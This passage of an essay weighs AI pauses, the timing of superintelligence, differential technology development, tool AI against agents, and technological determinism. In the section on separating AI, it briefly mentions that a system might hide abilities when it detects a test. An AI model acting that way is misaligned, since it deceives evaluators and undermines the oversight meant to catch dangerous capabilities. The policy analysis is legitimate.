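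The optimistic results also assume that governments will eventually respond sensibly to the danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes how this assumption could fail with AI. If the values of AI systems become fixed before people recognise the danger, people may underestimate it and never take the protective measures they could afford, and their greater wealth will be of little help once they are no longer in charge.

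In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth lowers risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner, and they do not present their work as a case against regulation. They recommend well-targeted measures that do little to slow broader progress. A temporary halt to the most dangerous AI work could qualify if it made that work safer.

### When waiting is worth the risk

A second invented example combines the two risks. Suppose people can build superintelligence now with a 10% risk of extinction, or wait ten years while safety research lowers the risk to 6%. If they succeed, superintelligence will remove every other threat to humanity's survival. Until then, those threats carry a constant yearly state risk.

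| Yearly state risk | Survival if people build now | Survival if they wait and the transition risk falls to 6% | Survival if they wait and it stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 90% | 92.1% | 88.2% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 89.4% | 85.6% |

At a state risk of 0.5% a year, the chance of getting through ten years is 0.995¹⁰, or about 95.1%. Multiplying this by the 94% chance of a successful transition gives waiting an overall success rate of 89.4%, slightly worse than building now. At 0.2% a year, waiting is clearly better. The two choices are equally good at a state risk of about 0.43% a year.

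Bostrom cites a general rule from Binder (2021) that people should stop waiting when another year of safety work would raise the odds of a successful transition by the same proportion as another year of state risk would lower the odds of reaching it.

The last column shows what happens if waiting does nothing to lower the transition risk. People still get ten more years before the transition, just as they got an extra year from the standstill, but their chance of a long future is lower. Anyone who proposes a pause for the sake of survival should therefore be able to say what will become safer during it.

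The example favors haste in one respect, because it assumes that success removes all the other threats. If superintelligence left those threats unchanged, people would face them whether or not they waited. Waiting would then be better at any level of state risk, as long as it lowered the risk of the transition.

Estimates of the state risk vary widely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the risk of extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year, so almost all of the risk must come from human activity. Their own figure of 0.1% a year would favour waiting in the example. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* quotes a much higher estimate from the blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of death or severe decline within a century at 50% or more if people don't get AI. If all of that were extinction, the risk would be about 0.7% a year, which would favour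 building now. But Alexander's forecast includes decline on the scale of Venezuela's, which is terrible for those who live through it but far from extinction.

*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* also points out that regulation of nuclear power probably slowed American economic growth for 45 years without causing a catastrophe. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* argues instead that where campaigners delayed reactors, people burned more coal because they still wanted more energy. Both points seem right. Halting one technology need not ruin a society, but the rest of the society keeps changing, and whatever people do instead has its own dangers.

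### From "it will happen" to "hasten it"

Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation is inevitable and conclude that people should accelerate it. In *The inevitability fetish*, jodi7768 separates three claims that people tend to conflate when they call AI inevitable: you can't stop it, you shouldn't stop it, and you should extend it as fast as you can. Getting from "it will happen" to "hasten it" also requires the premise that sooner is better. That may be true if the outcome is good but is usually false if it is bad, and an inevitable outcome could be either.

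Inevitability also affects what should count in the choice. Suppose that automation is certain to come, and that it will deprive many people of work that gave their lives meaning. A delay can only postpone that loss, and the same is true of automation's permanent benefits, which are just as certain to come. Anyone who leaves the loss out of the calculation because it is inevitable must therefore leave out those benefits too, and compare only the good and bad effects of waiting a few years.

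Ord makes a similar point about the agricultural revolution. People began farming independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it in any one place probably just brought its effects forward. In Ord's terms, that would make it an advancement rather than a speed-up, even though farming seems to have made later history move faster. The value of an advancement does not grow with the length of humanity's future. Ord raises the same doubt about many gains and enhancements, since somebody else might have produced the improvement later.

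The value of preventing extinction grows with the length of the future. If humanity could last a million years, bringing progress forward by a year would be worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near future. Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much more achievable, because bringing all progress forward by even a year might take an effort comparable to a year's work by everybody alive. On these figures, believing that a technology is coming anyway is a better reason to make its arrival safe than to hurry it.

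Barnett and colleagues have independent reasons for wanting automation soon. They expect material abundance, medical cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today, and possibly the end of chronic pain. Most people could still enjoy abundance if it came five years late. Medicine is the strongest part of their case because, even if a cure is inevitable, it can't help people who die before it arrives.

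The medical argument supports hurrying only if hurrying does not put the same patients in greater danger. Barnett and colleagues say that the benefits will probably far exceed the downsides, but the downside they discuss is the loss of a role for human labour, not the possibility that advanced AI kills people. Their argument also supports faster medical research more directly than the automation of every job. If people could develop the cures first and automate other work later, an example of differential technology development, they would have less reason to hurry the other automation.

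### What delay costs

Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that very advanced technology could eventually support a vast population living happy lives across the reachable universe. Each year of delay means that a great many of those lives never happen. He nevertheless concluded that standard utilitarians should maximise the safety of technological development rather than its pace, because extinction would lose that whole future and a delay only a small part of it.

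In 2026 he reached a far less patient conclusion by counting only the interests of people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, and superintelligence might save most of those who would otherwise die. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that AI-designed medicine could keep their risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the risk that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it immediately raises average life expectancy when

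(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure applies to a choice between launching now and never launching, and it depends on counting 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Few people would toss a coin that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. When Bostrom allows for this reluctance, immediate launch is best in fewer cases and the ideal waits are longer.

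He also considers what happens if safety improves with time. The best delay is then usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. The best delay is longest when safety work is neither very fast nor very slow, because very fast work soon makes further waiting unnecessary and very slow work makes waiting nearly useless. If the risk is extremely high and nothing reduces it, the best choice is never to launch.

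One of Bostrom's assumptions probably makes these delays too short. He turns the 40 years of remaining life into a constant yearly death rate of one in 40. But 62 million deaths a year in a population of about eight billion is closer to one in 130, because most people who have 40 years left will not die soon. The harm from a short delay depends on how many people die during it. Suppose the risk of a launch is 20%. At Bostrom's death rate, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by about two percentage points, but at the actual rate a reduction of about 0.6 points would be enough.

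Bostrom's advice for many of his scenarios is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that developers should reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, because safety researchers will learn fastest once they have the real system to study. Such a pause separates the advance from the outcome, since people would already have the technology but would not yet have fully deployed it. This works only if they can contain the system in the meantime and are willing to wait. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for example by driving the work into secret programmes.

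People would choose different dates. Someone old or seriously ill has little to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a later one, while a healthy young person can wait for better odds. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to those who are worst off would usually favour an earlier date. Future generations have no weight in these calculations. In an introductory note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but set it aside because of the paper's length.

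That omission matters greatly, because the case for putting safety above speed in *Astronomical Waste* rested on future lives. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the 2026 paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would cite its calculations as loose support for acceleration, despite its disclaimers about policy. A reply defended the focus on existing people as one component of a more plausible moral view.

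Delay could become less harmful, even for people alive now. Suppose it became clear that ordinary research, or AI well short of superintelligence, would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Bostrom calculates that people would then be less likely to die during a 50-year wait for superintelligence than they are today during a ten-year wait. A halt that stopped medical AI along with everything else would lose that chance, so the harm a halt does depends heavily on how narrowly people can target it.

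## Whether one part of a technology can be opposed without the rest

In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Wired, 2000), the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed that people give up some technologies before they were fully developed. He was worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules). Unlike an atomic bomb, which explodes once, an engineered virus or a tiny machine that copies itself could keep multiplying after it escaped. Joy also thought that knowledge alone might soon be enough to cause mass destruction, without the rare materials and large facilities needed to make a bomb.

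Joy rejected defences such as the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to protect the natural world with a kind of immune system made of nanomachines, objecting that it might attack the natural world instead. He thought the only realistic choice left was *relinquishment*, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He took hope from the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without demanding anything in return.

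The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared Joy's fears and had helped to inspire them. In his reply, *Promise and Peril* (2000), he asked whether people should give up all technology, whole fields such as nanotechnology, or only specific lines of work within a field. Kurzweil thought that giving up a whole field would deprive sick people of treatments and would not work anyway. Nanotechnology, for example, came from many separate projects to make things smaller. He thought a ban would drive the work underground and leave only terrorists and other irresponsible people with the expertise.

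He preferred what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example was a guideline that nanotechnologists should not build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. Another was a ban on self-copying machines that carry their own instructions. In Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", a machine would have to get those instructions from a secure central server, so it could not copy itself unless the server sent them. Researchers could still build nanomachines, including ones that copy themselves under supervision.

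Joy and Kurzweil were closer than Kurzweil's reply suggests. Kurzweil described Joy as wanting to halt research across broad fields, but Joy thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably good if developed carefully. Joy's proposal was more vague than sweeping, because he never said which knowledge people should stop pursuing. Kurzweil's was more precise, but someone could still secretly build a machine that carried its own instructions, a weakness it shared with the broad bans he criticised. A narrow ban at least lets responsible researchers stay in the field and work on defences.

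By 2005 Joy and Kurzweil agreed on a restriction. According to the Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil, Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication*, they objected to publishing the genome of the 1918 flu virus and called for international agreements to limit such publications. They also wanted a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses. Their plan would have restricted some publications while greatly expanding research in the same field.

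### Rate and direction

Fine-grained relinquishment makes sense only if a technology can develop in more than one direction. Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, gave economists a way to describe this. A *technological paradigm* is the knowledge, methods and basic designs that engineers in a field share, and a *technological trajectory* is the path of improvement they follow within it. This is narrower than the ordinary sense of a technology's trajectory, which also includes what people use the technology for. Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, give the example of aeroplanes, which engineers have improved in fairly regular ways, as measured by features such as speed, range and take-off weight.

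The theory is only partly encouraging for people who want to steer technology. Cimoli and Dosi argue that engineers mostly look for improvements close to the methods they already use, so a trajectory may hardly change even when prices do. At any given time, one or a few methods tend to be better than the rest whatever the prices. Suppose the best way to make a product takes two hours of labour and three units of energy, while a rival method takes three hours and four units. The rival method will cost more however heavily a government taxes energy.

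Lasting changes in prices or demand can still affect which paradigm succeeds when more than one is available, and Cimoli and Dosi think the effects are likely to be irreversible. Someone who wants to change a technology's direction will therefore usually do better to support a rival paradigm early than to press for changes within an established one.

In *Responsibility and the hidden politics of directionality* (2024), Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, compares innovation to a vector, a quantity that has a direction as well as a size. He concludes that politicians who worry about "falling behind" overlook direction, because one country can be behind another only if both are heading the same way.

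Stirling, O'Donovan and Ayre (2018) argue in *Which way?* that this mistake explains why people who object to genetically modified crops or nuclear power are so often called "anti-science". Many of these objectors want research to take a different direction. Activists pioneered renewable energy and ecological farming, often against strong opposition from mainstream scientific institutions. Someone who campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s and built wind turbines was not opposing progress in energy.

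This is a good answer to the charge that opposing one direction means opposing them all. But it doesn't show that a better direction always exists, or that people can reach it without the technology they oppose. A campaigner who rejects nuclear power, wind farms and new power lines may describe each objection as a choice of direction, but together the objections leave few options.

### Changing the order

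Even if nobody can prevent a dangerous technology forever, it may be possible to develop defences against it first. Bostrom proposed this strategy, *differential technology development*, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He doubted that people could prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential, or that a ban could ever stop all violations. An imperfect ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer may be good enough, because a little cheating does little harm, but a single breach of a ban on self-copying nanomachines could kill everyone. People can, however, affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore recommended delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies.

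Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and an effective defence against it in 20. The technology brings a 2% chance of catastrophe each year until the defence arrives.

| What people do | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 | 82% |
| Delay the danger by 3 years | Year 13 | Year 20 | 7 | 87% |
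| Hasten the defence by 2 years | Year 10 | Year 18 | 8 | 85% |
| Do both | Year 13 | Year 18 | 5 | 90% |
| Delay everything by 3 years | Year 13 | Year 23 | 10 | 82% |
| Slow everything to half speed | Year 20 | Year 40 | 20 | 67% |

Delaying every technology equally postpones the period of danger without shortening it, and slowing them all to half speed doubles the time people are exposed. The strategy requires delaying the dangerous technology more than the protective one, which is impossible if the protective one depends on it. If researchers cannot develop a vaccine until someone has made the virus, delaying the virus by three years delays the vaccine too.

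Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, applied the principle to whole portfolios of technologies and considered how protective technologies reduce risk. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter based partly on their paper, describes three ways:

- A *safety technology* modifies the risky technology, as carbon capture does with a coal-fired power station.
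- A *defensive technology* reduces the harm without changing the basic technology, as airbags do in a car.
- A *substitute technology* offers the same benefits with less risk, as solar power can in place of coal.

Safety technologies tend to work badly when people add them late. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with code locks. Sandberg notes that the armed forces resented the locks, took many years to adopt them properly, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

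People can hasten the arrival of a substitute, as they have with solar panels. The price of panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, so after ten doublings a panel costs about 11% of its original price. Subsidies that increase early sales therefore make later panels cheaper, even for buyers in countries that did not help fund the subsidies.

Speeding up a good technology also takes less agreement than stopping a bad one, since one willing funder may be enough. If ten funders each have an independent 70% chance of wrongly rejecting a useful project, the chance that all ten reject it is about 3%. But a ban can fail if even one developer ignores it.

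Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and influence its timing, as the strategy requires. Sandberg expects the strategy to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and often both good and bad. AI is one such technology. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to hurry, because it could help people deal with other dangers and they would have to face its own dangers at some point anyway. Sandberg applies the same principle to AI by putting progress on safety methods ahead of progress on capabilities, and the principle does not determine which of the two is right.

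Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version that puts defence first in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wanted to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as cleaner indoor air to prevent infections and software that is harder to hack. He also wanted to avoid giving a central authority the power to choose everyone's technologies.

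*d/acc: one year later*, Buterin's 2025 update, added a possible temporary halt to his plan for acceleration, in case superintelligence might arrive before good defences. He favoured making people legally liable for the harm their AI systems cause. If that was too weak, he suggested building the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large-scale AI hardware would need regular approval from several international bodies, which could approve all the machines or none.

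### Whether technology is a single system

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul denied that people could accept some technologies and reject others. In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, he used the word *technique* for all the methods that people adopt because they are the most efficient, including machines and ways of organising and persuading people. He held that these methods form a single system, since each creates a need for others. Cars, for example, need roads, fuel supplies, traffic laws and insurance. Ellul thought that efficiency would determine what people used, even if they hoped to keep the good uses and reject the bad ones.

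Ellul's example was atomic energy. He argued that the bomb was its simplest use, so anyone who encouraged atomic research had to go through the stage of building a bomb before reaching industrial power. Bombs did come before commercial power stations. But most countries that now have nuclear power stations have never built a bomb, so later countries did not have to develop the two together, even if the first one did.

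Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with homemade bombs in a campaign against industrial society, made a similar argument in a passage that Kurzweil quoted. Kaczynski argued that nobody can get rid of the bad parts of technology and keep only the good, because modern medicine, for example, depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on an economy rich enough to pay for the equipment. Kurzweil agreed that the benefits and risks are deeply entangled, but thought the benefits were worth the risks.

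The argument proves less than Kaczynski wanted, because dependence often runs in only one direction. Modern medicine depends on chemistry, so giving up chemistry would mean giving up modern medicine. But people could give up nerve gas with almost no effect on medicine, because the rest of chemistry doesn't depend on it. The more technologies depend on something, the more people lose by giving it up. Computing is therefore very hard to give up, while a particular weapon may be fairly easy.

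Shared knowledge is a more serious problem. Giving up nerve gas does not erase the chemistry needed to make it. A researcher who learns why a virus spreads easily can use the discovery to design a vaccine or a weapon, and the experiments for each may look the same until quite late. In such cases it is easier to separate the uses than the knowledge behind them, so a rule against the bad use has to work even as more people become able to break it.

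Joy wrote in his Wired essay that a ban becomes harder to verify as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. He thought that civilian and military nuclear technology had been reasonably separable, partly because other countries could detect bomb tests and measure radioactivity. He did not think the same of genetic engineering, nanotechnology or robotics. Companies were developing all three for commercial reasons, so inspectors would need access to private laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale. Joy thought this was possible, but that people would lose some privacy. Two parts of a technology may therefore be separable in principle even if inspectors cannot tell which one a laboratory is working on.

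### The Collingridge dilemma

Even if people can separate the parts of a technology, they may not know in time which part to oppose. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol partly followed this pattern. Public-health experts warned against it in the 1920s, after workers who made the lead compound had died of poisoning, but clinical studies of the harm to the wider public came only decades later, when cars and refineries around the world depended on it.

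Even experts whose job is to look for dangers can miss them. Sandberg tells the story of Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Soviet military censors saw no military value in his work and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop the stealth bomber.

The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. Sandberg thinks a danger is easier to foresee if it comes from a technology's defining feature. Before anyone had built a nuclear bomb, physicists knew it would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Foresight is also easier when a technology improves gradually, or spreads slowly enough for people to see its effects and respond, as they did with car safety. Collingridge advised choosing technologies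 that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be mistakes.

Some people identified the feared outcome of AI early. Joy wrote in 2000 that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030 and that humanity might not survive them. But he could not have known which line of software research would lead there, so he could not name a specific line to relinquish. People now know much more about which methods produce capable AI, and the companies that use those methods are among the most valuable in the world.

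### Tools and autonomous agents

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, proposed a dividing line for AI in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He considers AI systems most dangerous when they combine high intelligence, generality (the ability to do many kinds of task) and autonomy (the ability to act without supervision). He would not build systems that are strong in all three, but would continue to develop what he calls tool AI, which lacks at least one. For example, a self-driving car can be capable and autonomous without being general, and a system that answers questions on any subject can be capable and general without acting on its own.

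Barnett and colleagues reply that tools will lose to machines that need no human help. They compare two ways of cleaning a room. One gives a human cleaner better equipment, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm that picks up rubbish. The other uses a robot that cleans the room by itself. The equipment still requires a person in every room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

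Suppose cleaning a room takes a person an hour, and tools can do all but ten minutes of the work. One person with tools can clean six rooms an hour. If the tools become a hundred times faster, the person still cleans only six, because the ten minutes of human work remain. A company that cleans a thousand rooms an hour needs about 167 people with tools, or none if robots do all the work. As the machines get better and cheaper, the ten minutes of human work make up a larger share of the total cost.

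This is a persuasive argument that tools will not protect jobs for ever. It is less effective against Aguirre, whose rule would allow a cleaning robot because it is autonomous but not general. Companies could in principle automate a great many jobs with such specialised machines. His rule would therefore do little for someone who fears mass unemployment, though it might do a lot for someone who fears losing control of a generally capable machine.

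Barnett and colleagues could answer that the same competition favours general systems. One system that can learn any job may cost less to develop than a thousand specialised ones, and it can take on new jobs as they appear. This is probably true of much office work, where tasks change often and overlap. But this argument shows only that companies would choose general autonomous systems if they were free to. Aguirre wants governments to limit that freedom, so we cannot tell from the cleaning example whether his proposal would fail.

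In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, Drago argues that tools that help people could compete with systems that replace them, even without a ban. Drago co-founded a company that builds AI for individual users. He hopes for superhuman systems in narrow fields, like AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. He also expects that tools that help people will improve quickly, as solar panels did, because they have more potential customers than systems that replace people. He points out that Barnett and colleagues are themselves trying to change the order of development, by hurrying full automation before anyone has built good alternatives.

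Drago admits that he cannot guarantee success, and part of his case has weakened since he wrote it in 2025. AI agents were much less reliable then, and he relied on tools being more useful than agents. He also expects the market for tools to shrink if many people lose their jobs and can no longer pay for them. If he is right, people who want to support tools have to do so before automation has gone very far.

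### What would make AI separable

A tool is also easy to turn into an agent. If a system answers questions, a programmer can write a short program that asks it what to do next, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. The agent may not work well, but the more capable the system is, the less the programmer has to add. A rule that allows highly capable general tools but forbids agents therefore has to control what millions of users do with the tools.

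One alternative is to limit what systems can do and test them before release. This addresses the actual fear most directly, since a test can check whether a system can run for days without supervision or help someone make a biological weapon. But a company has to build a system before testing it, so a dangerous ability may already exist by then. Tests can also miss abilities that users later learn to bring out, or that a system does not display when it detects a test. And some abilities, such as finding security flaws in software, are useful to both defenders and attackers.

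Computing power, like uranium, is easier to inspect than what researchers know, because inspectors can look for a physical thing. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. Training the largest AI models meets only the first condition. Aguirre's proposal includes caps on the computation used to train and run a system.

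However, a cap on computation alone cannot distinguish a dangerous system from a large but harmless one, such as a climate model. It also becomes less strict as methods improve. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of six every year. After three years, developers who obey the cap could build systems that would once have needed 216 times the computation it allows. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, eventually to the amount of computation that universities and ordinary companies use.

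The best line between dangerous and useful AI systems would be a training method that only the dangerous ones needed. Some narrow systems can already be separated this way. A program trained only on protein data will not learn to run a company, however well it predicts protein shapes, so its developers could continue through a halt to general-purpose AI. The line is much less clear within general-purpose AI, because training a system to complete long tasks by itself also makes it a better programmer and researcher. Forbidding that training would make such systems less dangerous but also give up some of the work people most want from them.

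## The argument that physics and economics fix the course of technology

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows a course of its own, which largely fixes the course of society. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička distinguishes a strong form, in which technology develops by its own logic and dictates social change, from a weaker form that lets society influence technology in return. Barnett and colleagues defend something close to the strong form. They hold that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever people choose now. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

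1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions.
2. Once the prerequisites for an invention exist, somebody soon makes it.
3. Societies that develop separately arrive at the same basic technologies, because there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
4. Humanity cannot permanently forgo a technology that gives its users large, quick advantages they can't get any other way.
5. Machines that replace human workers entirely would give such advantages.
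6. So people will build those machines, and can affect only the date.

Most of the historical evidence in the essay concerns discovery. But a society can discover how to do something and decide not to do it, so the argument also depends on the claim that nobody can forgo a sufficiently useful technology.

### How much the order is fixed

Inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could have built a telescope before people learned to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues call this structure a "tech tree", a term from strategy games in which players must acquire some technologies before others. Such a tree rules out some orders of development but usually leaves a great many possible.

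Suppose a line of attacking technologies and a line of defensive technologies each have five steps, and each step requires the one before it in the same line. If neither line depends on the other, people can take the ten steps in 252 orders, including one in which they finish every defence before starting on attack. Even if each defensive step also requires the matching step in attack, 42 orders remain. Drago makes this point about computer security, where he sees no reason in principle why tools for attack must come before tools for defence. Economic incentives may favour one order, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

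### Inventions made twice

Inventors often arrive at the same invention independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found that aluminium could be made by passing an electric current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite, a method the industry still uses. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing an almost identical device the same day.

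The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 cases of independent multiple discovery in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). Their list includes calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and sunspots, which four astronomers discovered in 1611. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961) that this was the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. Publication may be part of the explanation, because it removes the reason to make a discovery again. Without it, many discoveries that look unique might have had a second discoverer a year or two later.

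This is good evidence that most inventors are replaceable. If Hall had gone into another trade, Héroult would still have given the world cheap aluminium. It is much weaker evidence that a whole society cannot abstain from a technology, because the people on the list were free to work on these problems and often had strong reasons to. Bell and Gray, for example, were both looking for ways to send several telegraph messages down one wire, which telegraph companies badly wanted.

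Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Barnett and colleagues write about the knowledge and tools but not about the attention, which a society can withdraw. Merton also warned that nobody knows how many scientists it takes to make a solution likely, since the records usually name only those who succeeded. If funders cut the number far enough, he thought, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time. He was worried about governments trying to save money on duplicate research, but the same reasoning applies to a government that wants to delay a discovery.

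A calculation shows how an invention can be nearly certain and still depend on what a society does. Suppose each team has a 5% chance of solving a problem in any year, independently of the others. With 100 teams, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 99.4%, and it is still 99.4% if one team gives up. With five teams, it is about 23%. A single team would need 20 years on average, and with no teams the problem would stay unsolved. The calculation leaves out improvements in tools, which may raise each remaining team's chances over time. Bostrom expected people to reach even neglected capabilities eventually for that reason.

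The list also gives little support to the claim that inventions come soon after they become possible. Ogburn and Thomas credit the principle of hydrostatics to Archimedes and to Simon Stevin, whose work they date to 1608, more than 1,800 years after Archimedes died. Gregor Mendel presented his laws of heredity in 1865, and biologists largely ignored them until three others found the same results in 1900. Even if these discoveries were inevitable, the gaps are too long to treat "somebody will do it" as a forecast for the next decade.

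A list of inventions also leaves out those that people could have made but didn't. Measuring how reliably people make an invention once they can would require counting these, and most of them are unknown. A few are known because someone made them later or somewhere else. Chinese labourers were using wheelbarrows by about the second century AD. Europeans seem to have made little or no use of them until the Middle Ages, although they had built carts for thousands of years and a wheelbarrow is simpler than a cart.

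Barnett and colleagues offer one example from AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that there was enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 only from about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The gap is short, but GPT-4 also depended on the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and on a company willing to risk a great deal of money on a single model. Drago points out that publishing the design was not the most profitable choice for Google, and that OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. If those decisions had gone differently, the computing power might have existed for longer before anyone used it to train such a model.

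The premise that inventions come soon after they become possible is also easy to make true by definition. It is always true if an invention counts as possible only once everything it turned out to need is in place, including people willing to pay for it. The premise can be tested only if the prerequisites are specified beforehand. It then probably holds for inventions that many well-funded people are trying to make. Advanced AI is certainly one of these at present, but only because people are funding it.

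### The wheel in Mexico

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spaniards had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list what the two societies nevertheless had in common, including irrigated farming, cities laid out on grids, currency, monumental stone buildings and a hereditary nobility. They conclude that certain technologies and social structures must emerge at certain stages of development.

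They also name the wheel among the things that distant civilisations developed independently, but Mexico is an awkward case. Its people knew about wheels and put them on small figures, usually described as toys, but did not build carts. A lack of roads does not explain this. Drago cites the raised causeways of the Maya, which were often ten to twelve feet wide and surfaced with lime cement. One ran almost straight for more than sixty miles.

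The usual explanation is that Mexico had no animals suited to pulling carts. Drago is not convinced, because people can push handcarts, and because the Incas, who had llamas, loaded goods onto the animals' backs instead of harnessing them. He may be underrating the explanation, since carts are less useful without strong animals, especially in steep or forested country, and the Aztecs moved a good deal of freight by canoe. But the explanation doesn't support the original claim. If the best way to move goods depends on the local animals and terrain, then societies facing the same problem can have good reasons to solve it differently, and we should expect them to converge only where conditions are alike.

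A list of similarities is hard to interpret without a list of differences. The Spaniards had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs had none of them. A fair test would choose a hundred technologies in advance and count how many each society had before they met. Barnett and colleagues don't attempt this. The result would be uncertain anyway, because only a handful of large societies developed in isolation.

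They support the claim with an analogy from biology. Vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, evolved eyes independently, and both kinds of eye have a lens, an iris and a retina. Drago answers that evolution has also produced a great deal of variety, such as spiders with eight eyes. The vertebrate eye is an even better counterexample. Its nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which creates a blind spot that octopuses don't have. Evolution produced the same general design twice, but vertebrates have kept the blind spot for hundreds of millions of years because of how their eyes first evolved.

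So technologies do tend to converge somewhat, and the tendency seems stronger for broad achievements such as farming and writing than for particular devices. Carts, for example, reached Mexico because the Spaniards conquered it.

### Competition as the mechanism

Conquest suggests a better argument for determinism than parallel invention does. Societies might end up with the same powerful technologies because those without them lose to those that have them. The political scientist Allan Dafoe described such a mechanism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) and called it "military–economic adaptationism". In his account, military and economic competition limits how technology and society can develop together.

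Competition can spread a technology in two ways. Rulers may see that a rival's new weapon or industry threatens them and adopt it themselves, even if they dislike what it does to their society. Or they may refuse, and the rival may conquer them, buy up their industries or draw away their people. In either case more of the world ends up using the technology, although perhaps nobody wanted that result. Competition could therefore make the course of technology hard to change without technology having any will of its own.

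The pressure to adopt a technology depends on how large an advantage it gives. Suppose two countries have economies of the same size, each growing at 2% a year, and one adopts a technology that raises its growth to 3%. Its economy will be twice as large as the other's after about 71 years. If the technology raises growth to 10%, this will take about nine years. Barnett and colleagues expect advanced AI to have the larger kind of effect, and a country without it to fall far behind quickly. If they are right about the economics, a government that abstained alone would see the consequences within a few elections.

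The idea that competition will drive people to build advanced AI is older than Mechanize. Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable* that the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that superintelligent machines offered so much that people would do anything to build them first. Fisher and Severini contrast Vinge, who thought a radical transformation of humanity was certain, with Bostrom, who thought it likely if technology kept developing and superintelligence proved feasible. They think such disagreements are largely about how history works, and that knowing more about current AI systems cannot settle them.

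Dafoe's mechanism requires rivals who are able and willing to exploit a society's weakness. After Japan's rulers ended a long period of civil war around 1600 and closed the country to most foreigners, they had little need to improve their firearms for some 250 years. American warships ended that isolation in the 1850s, and Japan then industrialised rapidly. Both determinists and their opponents can cite this case, because the isolation ended in rapid industrialisation but lasted about ten generations.

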